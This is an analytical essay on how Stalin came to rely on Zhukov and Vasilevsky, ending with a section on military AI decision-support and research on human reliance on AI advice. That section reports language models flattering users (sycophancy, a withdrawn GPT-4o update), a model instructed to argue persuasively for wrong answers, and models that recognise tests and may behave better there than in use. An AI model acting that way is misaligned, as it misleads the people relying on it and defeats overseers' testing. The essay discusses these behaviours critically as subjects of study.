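| Mars, autumn 1942 | Zhukov: encircle the Ninth Army | Agreed | Approve | Heavy losses, no encirclement |
| Offensives of February 1943 | No known objection | Attack everywhere | Attack everywhere | The Germans retook Kharkov |
| Kursk, April 1943 | Zhukov and Vasilevsky: wait. Rokossovsky: strike first | Uneasy, but perhaps already thinking of waiting | Wait | The German attack failed |
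| Belgorod, July 1943 | Zhukov and Vasilevsky: prepare first | Attack at once, by Zhukov's account | Wait eleven days | Soviet troops took Kharkov |

These decisions do not fit well with the usual story that Stalin ignored his generals until Stalingrad and listened to them afterwards. Most of the front commanders also wanted to attack in January 1942, though HistoryNet still describes this as a case of Stalin overruling his generals. Before Kharkov he followed a marshal's bad advice, and after Stalingrad he and his generals overreached together.

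Until 1943 Stalin usually accepted advice to attack and resisted advice to retreat or stay on the defensive, as he did at Kiev in 1941 and in the spring of 1942. Operation Uranus, the Stalingrad counteroffensive, was a plan to attack, so his approval does not show that he had become easier to restrain. At Kursk he accepted advice to wait. Kursk is therefore a better test of the explanations than Stalingrad, although writers more often choose Stalingrad as the turning point.

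### Khrushchev's charge

Khrushchev did not think that Stalin had changed. He told the party congress in 1956 that Stalin did not know the basics of conducting a battle, and that as late as the end of 1941 he was demanding frontal counter-attacks and the recapture of one village after another. Losses were heavy, he said, until the generals managed to switch to flexible manoeuvres. He also said that Stalin never admitted a mistake to anyone, and gave the example of a meeting after the war at which Stalin flew into a rage when Mikoyan remarked that Khrushchev must have been right to telephone about Kharkov in 1942.

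The charge that Stalin did not admit his mistakes is believable. When he wrote to the Southwestern Front's council about Kharkov in June 1942, he blamed everyone but himself. But he could have changed his behavior without admitting that he had been wrong, and a dictator has obvious reasons not to admit mistakes to his colleagues. His ideas about tactics had also begun to change by January 1942, when he told every front to concentrate on one sector, though he spread the army's overall effort far too widely.

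Khrushchev never explained how the generals managed to change the way the army fought. Stalin approved every major operation, so they needed his consent. Operation Uranus could not have happened if he had kept rejecting their advice, so he must have learned something. Khrushchev had little reason to explain this, because he wanted to credit the victory to the Party, the army and the people, and a Stalin who had improved would have deserved a share of the credit.

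### The marshals' answer

After Khrushchev fell in 1964, the marshals could defend Stalin in print, and with him the command they had belonged to. In their account, he made grave mistakes early in the war and became a capable commander after Stalingrad. Zhukov credited him with the ability to see what mattered most in a strategic situation. Vasilevsky wrote that, judging by the Stavka's documents, Stalin was equal to his task as supreme commander. Bagramyan left the Kremlin convinced that Stalin was well trained in military theory.

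The account of Stalin blundering first and learning later suited the marshals, who had an interest in shifting the blame for defeats. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Seweryn Bialer's collection of Soviet war memoirs, found this slant in generals everywhere. The account may still be true, but the date of the change is doubtful, given how far Stalin and his generals overreached in February 1943.

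The historian Kirill Anderson puts the change earlier. He told Carr, in *Stalin and his generals*, an interview for a history website, that by the middle of 1942 Stalin was concentrating on politics, telling the soldiers what to do and letting them decide how to do it. The division was less clear than that, since Stalin still gave detailed military orders. In October 1942 he was ordering the defenders of Stalingrad to fortify every house, and in April 1945 he fixed the number of guns for each kilometre of the attack on Berlin. Anderson is more convincing about the generals. He says that the first battles with the Germans had shaken the commanders of 1941, that most of them had little military experience, and that they learned as the war went on.

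### Roberts and his critics

In *Stalin's Wars* (2006), the best-known modern defence of Stalin's war leadership, Geoffrey Roberts accepts that Stalin made serious mistakes, especially early on, but argues that Stalin learned from them. Roberts thinks historians have relied too much on Khrushchev, according to *Cold Warrior* (2007), a review of the book in the Dublin Review of Books. For the first months of the war, Roberts values Stalin mainly as a political leader who steadied the country. In November 1941, with the Germans close to Moscow, Stalin insisted on holding the usual parade in Red Square, and the troops marched from it straight to the front.

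In *Stalin's Wars*, an interview with Leonard about the book, Roberts says that Stalin began to grasp the strategic situation during the battle of Moscow in late 1941. The generals were learning too, and Stalin took their advice as it improved. Roberts calls Zhukov's praise of Stalin self-serving, because it implies that Stalin learned his skill from generals like Zhukov. Roberts's best example of Stalin's strategic grasp is Stalingrad, where Stalin saw that a long defence of the city would draw the Germans into a trap while the Red Army prepared to close it.

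This explanation usefully considers both Stalin and his generals. Stalin may have followed advice more often because it had improved, not because he had become more modest. But the explanation only partly fits his decisions, because Budyonny's advice about Kiev and Shaposhnikov's warning about Kharkov were already good when he rejected them. The battle of Moscow is also an awkward starting point, since Stalin followed it with an offensive that was far too wide, and most of his front commanders supported him.

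The Dublin Review of Books makes a similar objection about Kiev. Its reviewer puts the loss there at more than 520,000 killed or captured and blames it entirely on Stalin's refusal to let his commanders withdraw. Blaming him entirely goes too far, since the Germans would also have inflicted heavy losses on a retreating army. The reviewer adds that Stalin's reputation as a great commander owed much to his propaganda machine, whereas Roberts treats that reputation as the common-sense view of the time.

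Other critics object to what Roberts leaves out or plays down. Open Letters Monthly's *In Praise of the Practitioner* accuses him of quoting only the most metaphorical passages of Order No. 227, under which, it says, the army legally executed an estimated 158,000 men. That figure is probably too high for a single order, because a Hoover Institution review of Roberts's later biography of Zhukov cites him as giving the same figure for the whole war. The historian Andrew Bacevich, in The National Interest's *Man of Steel, Re-forged*, complains that Roberts credits the victory to Stalin personally rather than to the generals or the Red Army. Bacevich's main objections, which Roberts lists and answers in *Report and Retort*, concern the wartime alliance, the nature of statecraft and the historian's duty to judge Stalin's crimes. All three are compatible with the view that Stalin became a better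 commander.

### What defeat taught Stalin, and what it taught Hitler

The simplest explanation of such an improvement, that Stalin learned from disastrous mistakes, is only partly right, because his caution after each defeat never lasted long. A month after the victory at Moscow he attacked almost everywhere. He was patient at Stalingrad after the defeats of May 1942, then overreached again after winning there. He waited at Kursk after Manstein retook Kharkov, then returned to broad offensives in the autumn of 1943. Stalin seems to have responded to his most recent victory or defeat more than to any settled view of his own judgement. His generals mostly grew cautious and ambitious at the same times he did, which is one reason it is hard to find cases of them restraining him.

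Hitler is a useful comparison because he was failing at about the same time. His second great offensive in the Soviet Union, which he had shaped more closely than the first, stalled in September 1942. *Hitler in Vinnica* (Hürter and Uhl, 2015) describes the crisis that followed at his headquarters near the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia. Hitler blamed his generals and quarrelled most fiercely with Alfred Jodl, the head of the armed forces' operations staff and perhaps his closest military adviser.

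Until recently historians knew Hitler's side of this quarrel only at second hand, from the recollections of generals who had reputations to protect. Then a shorthand record of a talk on 18 September between Hitler and Wilhelm Keitel, chief of the armed forces high command, turned up among captured German papers in a Russian military archive. It gives Hitler's arguments word for word. Six days after that talk Hitler dismissed Halder, the army's chief of staff, and in the same month Stalin approved the plan for Uranus.

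Defeat alone cannot explain Stalin's change, because it made Hitler less willing to defer to his generals. One likely reason for the difference is that Hitler had had more success overruling his officers. Roberts told the French magazine Guerres & Histoire that Hitler was in many respects a good war leader, citing his creation of independent tank units despite the military's opposition. In August 1941 Hitler also sent Guderian south against Guderian's advice, which led to the victory at Kiev. Stalin lost four armies in the same battle after overruling his own generals. The battle may have taught the two dictators opposite lessons, though neither is on record as drawing them.

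Stalin and Hitler also differed in whom they punished. Stalin blamed his generals as readily as Hitler did, but after Kharkov he blamed the field commanders who had promised success and promoted Vasilevsky, who had not. Hitler dismissed the head of his army staff. Stalin may simply have had better proposals to choose from. Zhukov and Vasilevsky could propose an attack, which he always liked, while German generals with exhausted troops could propose little except giving something up. This comparison is not enough to determine how much each difference mattered.

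### Proven advisers, better reports and a better army

By the autumn of 1942 Stalin had found advisers he trusted, though he did not choose them simply for winning battles. A commander's last success did not reliably show whether his next plan would work. Zhukov had held Leningrad and Moscow, but he had failed at Vyazma and was about to fail at Rzhev. Timoshenko had retaken Rostov before he lost his armies at Kharkov.

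Roberts offers another reason for Stalin's trust in Zhukov. The Hoover Institution review quotes his judgement, based on Zhukov's orders and conversations during the battle of Moscow, that Zhukov carried out orders "without demur" and expected the same of his subordinates. Roberts thinks this discipline endeared Zhukov to Stalin far more than the outspokenness Zhukov claimed in his memoirs. If Roberts is right, Zhukov earned his influence by obeying, which weakens the view that Stalin had learned to value men who argued with him. The influence could still have been real, because an adviser who rarely objects may carry more weight when he does, as Zhukov perhaps did at Kursk.

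Stalin's trust in his generals did not depend on the outcome at Kursk. In May 1943, two months before the battle, the State Defence Committee named Zhukov and Vasilevsky first and second deputy commissars of defence, as *The Change Of Seasons* records. Stalin promoted them while their advice to wait was still untested.

Stalin was also getting better reports from the fronts, because Zhukov and Vasilevsky could check what commanders told him, though the false alarms of May 1943 show that the information was not always accurate. The effect of better information is hard to separate from that of better advice, because the two men were also his main advisers.

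The army was also improving, which made some advice safer to follow. *The Change Of Seasons* describes how the army formed 28 rifle corps headquarters in 1942. These replaced improvised groups in which one division's staff had to direct several divisions, usually without enough officers or radios. From September the army also created mechanised corps, which gave the tanks more infantry support. Soviet factories reportedly built more than 24,000 tanks that year, over three times as many as in 1941.

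Defence had been a particular weakness. In a passage that Soviet censors cut from his memoirs, Zhukov admitted that prewar Soviet military theory had paid little attention to strategic defence. The Hoover review, drawing on an essay by Condoleezza Rice, adds that the 1942 field regulations were the first to treat defence as a normal form of combat. In 1941 the army did not know how to build deep defences, so advice to Stalin to wait behind them would have been hard to carry out. By 1943 Rokossovsky's troops could build them in a few months.

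Better officers and equipment therefore help to explain why Stalin could risk waiting at Kursk, but not why he refused to leave Kiev. Budyonny was asking him to save an army, and its weakness was a further reason to withdraw it.

### Skilled generals and the fear of a coup

A dictator also has to consider that his generals might overthrow him. Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for organizing an army to prevent this, often in ways that make it fight less well. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) uses the idea to explain why some authoritarian armies fight well and others badly, looking at how they handle promotion, training, command and information.

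A ruler who builds an army for war promotes officers on merit and trains them hard. He lets field commanders make decisions quickly and has units share what they know with each other and with headquarters. A ruler who fears a coup punishes or demotes able officers, restricts training exercises, keeps decisions at the centre and prevents officers from exchanging information, because the skills and contacts that win battles would also help officers seize power.

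Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, tests the argument on North and South Vietnam. She expects the fear of a coup to be strongest where political institutions are weak and politicians and soldiers have long been hostile to each other. In such states, she argues, even a severe foreign threat overcomes the fear only slowly and partly, if at all. She finds that rulers who fear a coup often hold back their officers' military skill because they fear it, whereas James Quinlivan had earlier thought that such rulers would train their officers better, since skilled officers would understand how risky a coup was.

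The Red Army of 1941 looks much like a coup-proofed army, since its command had been purged, it had commissars, and it needed Moscow's permission to retreat. By the end of 1942 Stalin had relaxed only some of these controls. Talmadge writes that in an army organised purely for war, two commanders never give different orders to the same soldiers, but Stalin's representatives could still issue orders to front commanders. The change was slow and partial, much as Talmadge would expect.

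Talmadge's theory explains the timing less well. Germany threatened the Soviet state most in the summer and autumn of 1941, when Stalin brought back the commissars and had Pavlov shot. He abolished the commissars' powers more than a year later. Talmadge could answer that the effect takes time, but then almost any date would fit. Her two signs of danger also conflict in the Soviet case. The Communist Party was a strong institution, and no Soviet general had come close to seizing power, yet the Party had distrusted its officers since the Civil War.

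Konstantin Sonin, who co-wrote the purge study, and Georgy Egorov model the dictator's problem formally in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. The political scientist Gehlbach calls it the first model of how autocrats trade loyalty against competence. A vizier here is a ruler's chief subordinate, whom plotters may try to win over. A competent vizier can judge whether a plot is strong enough to succeed, and so whether to join it. An incompetent one cannot, and may stay loyal because joining is too risky. An insecure ruler may therefore prefer a mediocre vizier.

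Suppose that one plot in four is strong enough to win if the vizier joins it, that no plot can win without him, and that a vizier who backs a losing plot gets nothing. The plotters offer him three times what his post is worth. A vizier who cannot judge plots sees a one-in-four chance of winning, so he values the offer at three-quarters of his post and refuses it. A vizier who can judge them accepts whenever the plot is strong. One plot in four therefore overthrows the ruler if his vizier can judge plots, and none does if he cannot.

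Adding a foreign enemy to the example can change the ruler's choice. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that somebody plots against him. The able vizier then adds about five percentage points to the ruler's risk of falling, which a cautious ruler might find too much in peacetime. But if the mediocre vizier makes defeat in a war twenty percentage points more likely, and defeat would end the regime, the able one becomes the safer choice. On this reasoning, Stalin could keep Voroshilov at the head of the army in the 1930s but needed Zhukov in the 1940s. The war may also have made a coup less tempting, since whoever overthrew Stalin in 1942 would have had to fight the Germans in his place.

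A later model by Egorov and Sonin makes Stalin's change harder to explain. In it, repression lowers the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore values loyalty even more and competence less, and makes worse decisions that nobody can stop. The purge of 1937–38 and the disasters of 1941 fit this pattern well. But the model also implies that Stalin would keep his old friends in command, yet he removed both Voroshilov and Budyonny from important commands within three months of the invasion. The German advance is the most obvious explanation for this departure.

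The best evidence that Stalin was weighing the danger of defeat against the danger of powerful generals is that he took back direct control of the fronts as Germany weakened, and sent Zhukov to Odessa a year after the victory. If he had deferred to his generals only because he had learned they were good at their work, he would have had no reason to push the most successful of them away. But the quarrel of 1946 was about politics and credit, and Stalin could have feared Zhukov's popularity while still respecting his judgement about battles.

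Zhukov's later career suggests that the fear was not absurd, although the Hoover review reports that Roberts found no sign of disloyalty to Stalin. After Stalin died in 1953, Zhukov carried out the arrest of Lavrenty Beria, one of the most powerful Soviet leaders. He then backed Khrushchev against his rivals, but in October 1957 Khrushchev had him removed on the charge of weakening the Party's control over the army. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a theory of dictators and their right-hand men in which the subordinate can try to take power. As far as anyone knows, Zhukov never tried to, though he helped decide who ruled after Stalin.

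### Agreement mistaken for deference

Some doubt that there was much change to explain. The article *Stalin and repressions against command staff of Army and Navy in 1945-1953* concludes that Stalin's attitude to his senior officers was virtually the same after the war as before it. He used intrigue, arrests, torture and executions to stop other commanders from rivalling his fame. Khrushchev recalled Stalin telling him after the war that before each operation Zhukov would pick up a handful of earth, smell it and say whether the attack could begin. Khrushchev suspected that Stalin had invented the story to belittle Zhukov.

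Stalin's treatment of his generals in peacetime is weak evidence of how he took their advice in wartime, but the sceptics have a stronger argument in the fact that he kept the last word on every major wartime operation. In History Ireland's *Stalin's victory?*, Roberts writes that Stalin shared the military glory with his generals, Zhukov above all, but does not suggest that he shared the supreme command. Roberts told Guerres & Histoire that everything in the Soviet Union centred on Stalin until the end of the war. Britain, by contrast, had a political alternative to Churchill after 1940.

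Stalin could have the last word and still defer to his advisers, since only someone free to refuse advice can defer to it. The more serious difficulty is that he often wanted what they recommended, as with Operation Mars and the offensives of February 1943, or left no sign of what he had wanted, as with Operation Uranus. That leaves two wartime cases in which he seems to have given up his own preference on their advice, the delay before Belgorod and the long wait at Kursk, when he was at times tempted to attack. The evidence for both comes mainly from what Zhukov and Vasilevsky wrote.

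The marshals' memoirs also make deference look wiser than it may have been. When a leader and his adviser disagree over two courses of action, deferring improves the results only if the adviser is right in more than half of such disagreements. In the memoirs the adviser is nearly always right, because generals seldom write about their own bad advice. Other sources record some of it. In June 1941 Zhukov persuaded Stalin to continue tank attacks that Kirponos wanted to stop, with terrible results. Timoshenko was wrong about Kharkov, and in the spring of 1942 the General Staff wrongly expected the main German attack at Moscow. A leader who had received all this advice had some reason to be wary of more, though that hardly excuses the refusal at Kiev, where Stalin himself described the encirclement that was about to happen.

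The decisions in the table count against Khrushchev's claim that Stalin never learned, since the Stalin of early 1942 would probably not have waited through two false alarms before Kursk. They better fit a limited change, in which the defeats of 1942 and March 1943 led him to give more weight to two particular men when they advised patience, and only on military questions. The table cannot show whether he did this because he had come to doubt his own judgement or because his army had become strong enough to wait, since both could have been true by April 1943. It also cannot show how much the foreign threat mattered, because Germany was a deadly enemy at the time of every decision listed.

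By Zhukov's own account, which is the only evidence for the conversation, he told Stalin on 29 July 1941 to give up Kiev. If he did, Stalin rejected a call for caution from the same man whose caution he accepted in 1943. Zhukov's ability alone could not explain that difference, and the cause would have to lie in Zhukov's later record, in the army or in Stalin himself.

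## AI advisers and how leaders learn to rely on them

Whatever his reasons for changing, Stalin took nearly two years and lost several armies before he gave so much weight to the advice of Zhukov and Vasilevsky. Commanders now also take advice from software, and researchers have begun to test whether people can learn from experience how far to trust it.

### What military AI systems do, and who decides

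An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to inform or recommend human decisions. The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit them, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Language models let users ask about the data in plain English. Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), and the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran. Ukraine and Israel have their own systems, and China is experimenting with them, according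 to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

The pace makes that assurance harder to judge. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about one every four minutes, day and night, though many teams were working at once. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The US military also wants a tool that offers commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

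Choosing a target is a much smaller decision than whether to give up Kiev. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think similar systems could help supply ammunition and plan air sorties, a process that now takes 72 hours, but they leave decisions at higher levels of command for later papers. Most of the evidence on how people use AI advice comes from students, cadets and paid volunteers, so it applies to heads of government only by analogy.

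### Cohen's unequal dialogue

*Supreme Command* (2002), by the American political scientist Eliot Cohen, is a well-known account of how a leader should treat expert advisers. Cohen argued against the view that politicians should set the aims of a war and leave its conduct to soldiers. He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, and found that all four questioned their generals constantly, often about details, and expected blunt answers. He called this an "unequal dialogue" because both sides spoke freely but the civilian had the final say.

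On this view, a leader may override his advisers as long as he has tested their advice first. Stalin came fairly close to this before Kursk, when he questioned Zhukov and consulted the front commanders before deciding. He also asked questions on 11 September 1941, but he learned little because Kirponos was too exposed to defend the retreat his own command wanted. Cohen's four leaders got more useful answers because they could dismiss a general but could hardly have him shot.

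A commander can question a language model for as long as he likes, and it has no reason to fear him. Questioning it may not improve his judgement, but experimenters can test whether it does.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

People misuse automated advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice when one's own evidence should have led one to reject it, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice that is better than one's own judgement. Both errors have killed people. In 2003 two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because of faults in the batteries' automatic tracking and identification and partly because crews left the automated settings on by default. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,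 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

Leaders need more than a general attitude to machines to avoid both errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is usually right will often do well, but is complying rather than relying on it appropriately. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a condition from older research on automation, that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, a leader's trust in an adviser is unwarranted if it comes from flattery, even when the adviser is good.

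*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest early experiment on national security decisions. The 2022 survey covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

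Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the least knowledgeable switched their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and the most knowledgeable 16 per cent. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to know its limits. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable rests on few people. The switching rate also doesn't show whether people were right to rely on the advice. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because chatbots have since given far more people some experience of AI.

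Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, apart from the practice scores.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
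| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They were also much better at the task, while the public's practice score was barely above guessing, and people who can see the answer themselves need advice less. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. They think military training and teaching about AI may explain it, but the two surveys took place three years apart, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups.

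The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are about what one would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they did, a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer when the AI agreed would count as averse to algorithms. True aversion would then be much rarer than 44 per cent, and the finding that cadets were as averse as the public would be unproven.

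The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, and the cadets relied on it because nobody had shown them the adviser's record.

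The experiment recorded what each participant thought before the advice arrived, whereas historians usually have to reconstruct Stalin's earlier opinion from his advisers' memoirs.

### Whether people learn from results

People can quickly learn to interpret an AI adviser's confidence if they see the result of each decision immediately. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 online volunteers 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI named the more common colour and gave its confidence as a percentage. The volunteers judged whether it was right and immediately learned the answer. The AI was right exactly half the time, so its confidence was the only clue. Volunteers with an overconfident AI improved from 55 per cent accuracy in the first ten rounds to 87 per cent in the last ten, and those with an underconfident AI improved from 62 to 88 per cent.

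Li and Steyvers reversed the signal for one group, so that the AI was right more often when it was less confident. That group reached only 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of its members never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups. Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model in which each person has a general level of trust in the AI and a sensitivity to its confidence. Both change after each round in proportion to how surprising the result was. The people who failed had learned to ignore the AI's confidence, but not to treat high confidence as a sign that it was more likely to be wrong. People can therefore correct for an adviser who always exaggerates, but many cannot correct for one who is most confident when wrong.

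People learn how accurate an AI is more slowly when the work is more varied. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with an AI whose accuracy differed from task to task. After each round they learned whether the AI had been right and stated how accurate they expected it to be. Their expectations moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

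Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of the AI was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three or four points higher. This is reasonable if skill at one task predicts skill at another, but it can give an adviser unearned credit. Zhukov had saved Moscow before he planned Operation Mars, but that success did not make his plan for the Rzhev offensive any better.

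In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3 per cent of the stated expectations did not change after a result. When people did change their estimate, they moved it almost as far as Bayes' rule required. The average therefore combined many occasions when people kept their estimate with fewer when they changed it by about the right amount. Biswas and colleagues caution that people who gave the same number may have changed their minds too slightly to report it.

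*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) has the most worrying results. Participants, mostly psychology students, answered 30 questions about physics, probability, facts and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations the researchers controlled how often the AI was right. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table gives the share of participants it persuaded.

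| Last question | Did participants learn the right answers? | AI right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
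| One the participant had confidently got right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. With feedback, people distinguished between the two, but after four errors in a row the bad adviser still persuaded 61 per cent of those who were unsure. Trust started high and fell only when people saw the AI make mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to build up gradually.

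### A record of six decisions and a record of 500

Suppose a hypothetical general has advised a leader on six major decisions and was right about five. The leader began with no idea how good the general was, so he considered every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Under Bayes' rule, he can then estimate the general's accuracy by adding one to the number of right answers, adding two to the number of decisions, and dividing the first by the second. This gives six divided by eight, or 75 per cent.

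The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent chance that the general's true accuracy lies between about 48 and 95 per cent and a one in 16 chance that he is worse than a coin toss. One more mistake would lower the estimate to 67 per cent. A leader who adjusted only half as far as Bayes' rule requires, as Biswas and colleagues' participants did on average, would estimate the general's accuracy at about 63 per cent after the first six decisions.

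Suppose an AI has given the right answer in 375 of 500 test cases. Its estimated accuracy is again about 75 per cent, but the 90 per cent range is only about 72 to 78. No general will advise on 500 major decisions, so a general's accuracy cannot be estimated this precisely.

The range holds only for cases like the tests, however. If one wartime decision in five is of a new kind, and the AI might get all or none of those right, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. The 500 results may be no guide to a decision unlike any of the tests. The general's six decisions also differed from one another, and people may disagree about which he got right. Historians still argue about whether Mars was meant as a diversion, and it would be easier to count as a success if it was.

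A leader also needs to know who is likely to be right when he and his adviser disagree, and he cannot learn this from either record. Suppose there are only two options, and the leader and the AI make mistakes independently. If the leader is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, the AI will be right in two out of three disagreements, and he should defer to it. If he is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI will be right in only 43 per cent of disagreements, and he should keep to his own view. Real mistakes are seldom independent, because leaders and advisers often work from the same reports. To find out how good his own judgement is, a leader must write down his view before he asks for advice.

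### Results that come late or not at all

Stalin quickly saw the results of his greatest mistake. Eight days after he refused to let Kirponos leave Kiev, German infantry were in the city. The losses that followed were too large to hide from him, even though his staff gave him false figures about much else.

An officer who approves a strike can see the explosion on video within minutes, but may not learn until much later, if ever, who was in the building and whether the strike helped to win the war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November 2026, analyses early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. Shabibi wrote it for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. He found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm, and reports that civilian harm increased when the US military introduced it, though other changes in the campaign could have caused the increase. The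 analysis came out too late for officers who relied on these tools at the time to learn from it.

Business leaders have a similar problem with strategy. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that executives who must wait years for results should meanwhile check the assumptions and evidence behind a recommendation. It also warns that a check can confirm only that the advice sounds plausible. Stalin could have made such a check in August 1941, when he and Shaposhnikov agreed with the forecast that German tanks would come down behind Kiev. Each bridge the Germans took over the Desna or the Dnieper was evidence for that forecast weeks before the encirclement was complete.

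### Advisers that change

Zhukov and Vasilevsky advised Stalin from 1942 until nearly the end of the war, so what he learned about them in one year was still useful in the next. AI models rarely last as long. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used, so a leader who had worked out when to trust it would have to start again with its successor. Developers also change models while keeping their names. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it had made the model flatter its users.

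Leaders can also drop an adviser for political reasons, without anyone having to show that its advice was bad. According to CSIS, Anthropic's model Claude supplied Maven's language abilities until 2026, when the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

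An army can test each new version of an AI adviser on the same 500 cases before relying on it, whereas Stalin had to learn about each new commander from real battles. But test results show how a model will behave in use only if it behaves the same way in both. Some recent models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and a model that behaves better in those cases will behave worse in use than it did in testing. Famous battles also make poor test cases. A language model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of how the battle of Kiev ended, so good advice about September 1941 might come from memory rather than judgement.

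### Contradiction and flattery

Fear kept Stalin's officers from contradicting him. A language model may agree too readily for another reason. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to give answers that users want to hear. Like Stalin, the user may receive a series of answers that support him and be unable to tell whether the facts or his own hints produced them.

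Flattery also makes bad advice more effective. Jones and colleagues analysed the conversations and found that flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with success. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard resisted best.

Leaders can guard against a sycophantic model more easily than against a frightened general. Stalin's questions to Kirponos in August 1941 made plain which answer was safe. A commander using a language model can describe the situation without giving his own opinion, then open a new conversation, say he favours the opposite course, and see whether the advice changes. If it does, the advice depends more on his stated opinion than on the facts. This test works only if the model does not remember earlier conversations and the commander includes the facts that count against his view.

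### Rival advisers and the cost of being wrong

Stalin often had advisers who disagreed. Shaposhnikov and Timoshenko gave him opposite advice about Kharkov in 1942, and he followed the wrong advice. In June 1943 Vatutin wanted to strike first at Kursk, while Zhukov and Vasilevsky wanted to wait. Stalin was still waiting when the Germans attacked, and waiting turned out to be right. Disagreement gave him a choice and a reason to ask questions, but he still had to judge which adviser to believe.

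The Pentagon depended on Anthropic's language model alone until the two quarrelled. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said afterwards that it would never again be "single-threaded" on one model, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply theirs for classified networks. Several models may still make the same mistake, because their developers train them on much of the same text, and in a system such as Maven they would receive the same sensor data. In January 1942 most of Stalin's front commanders agreed partly because they all had the same inflated reports of German losses. A human staff with its own sources of information would be a more independent rival to an AI adviser than a second AI would.

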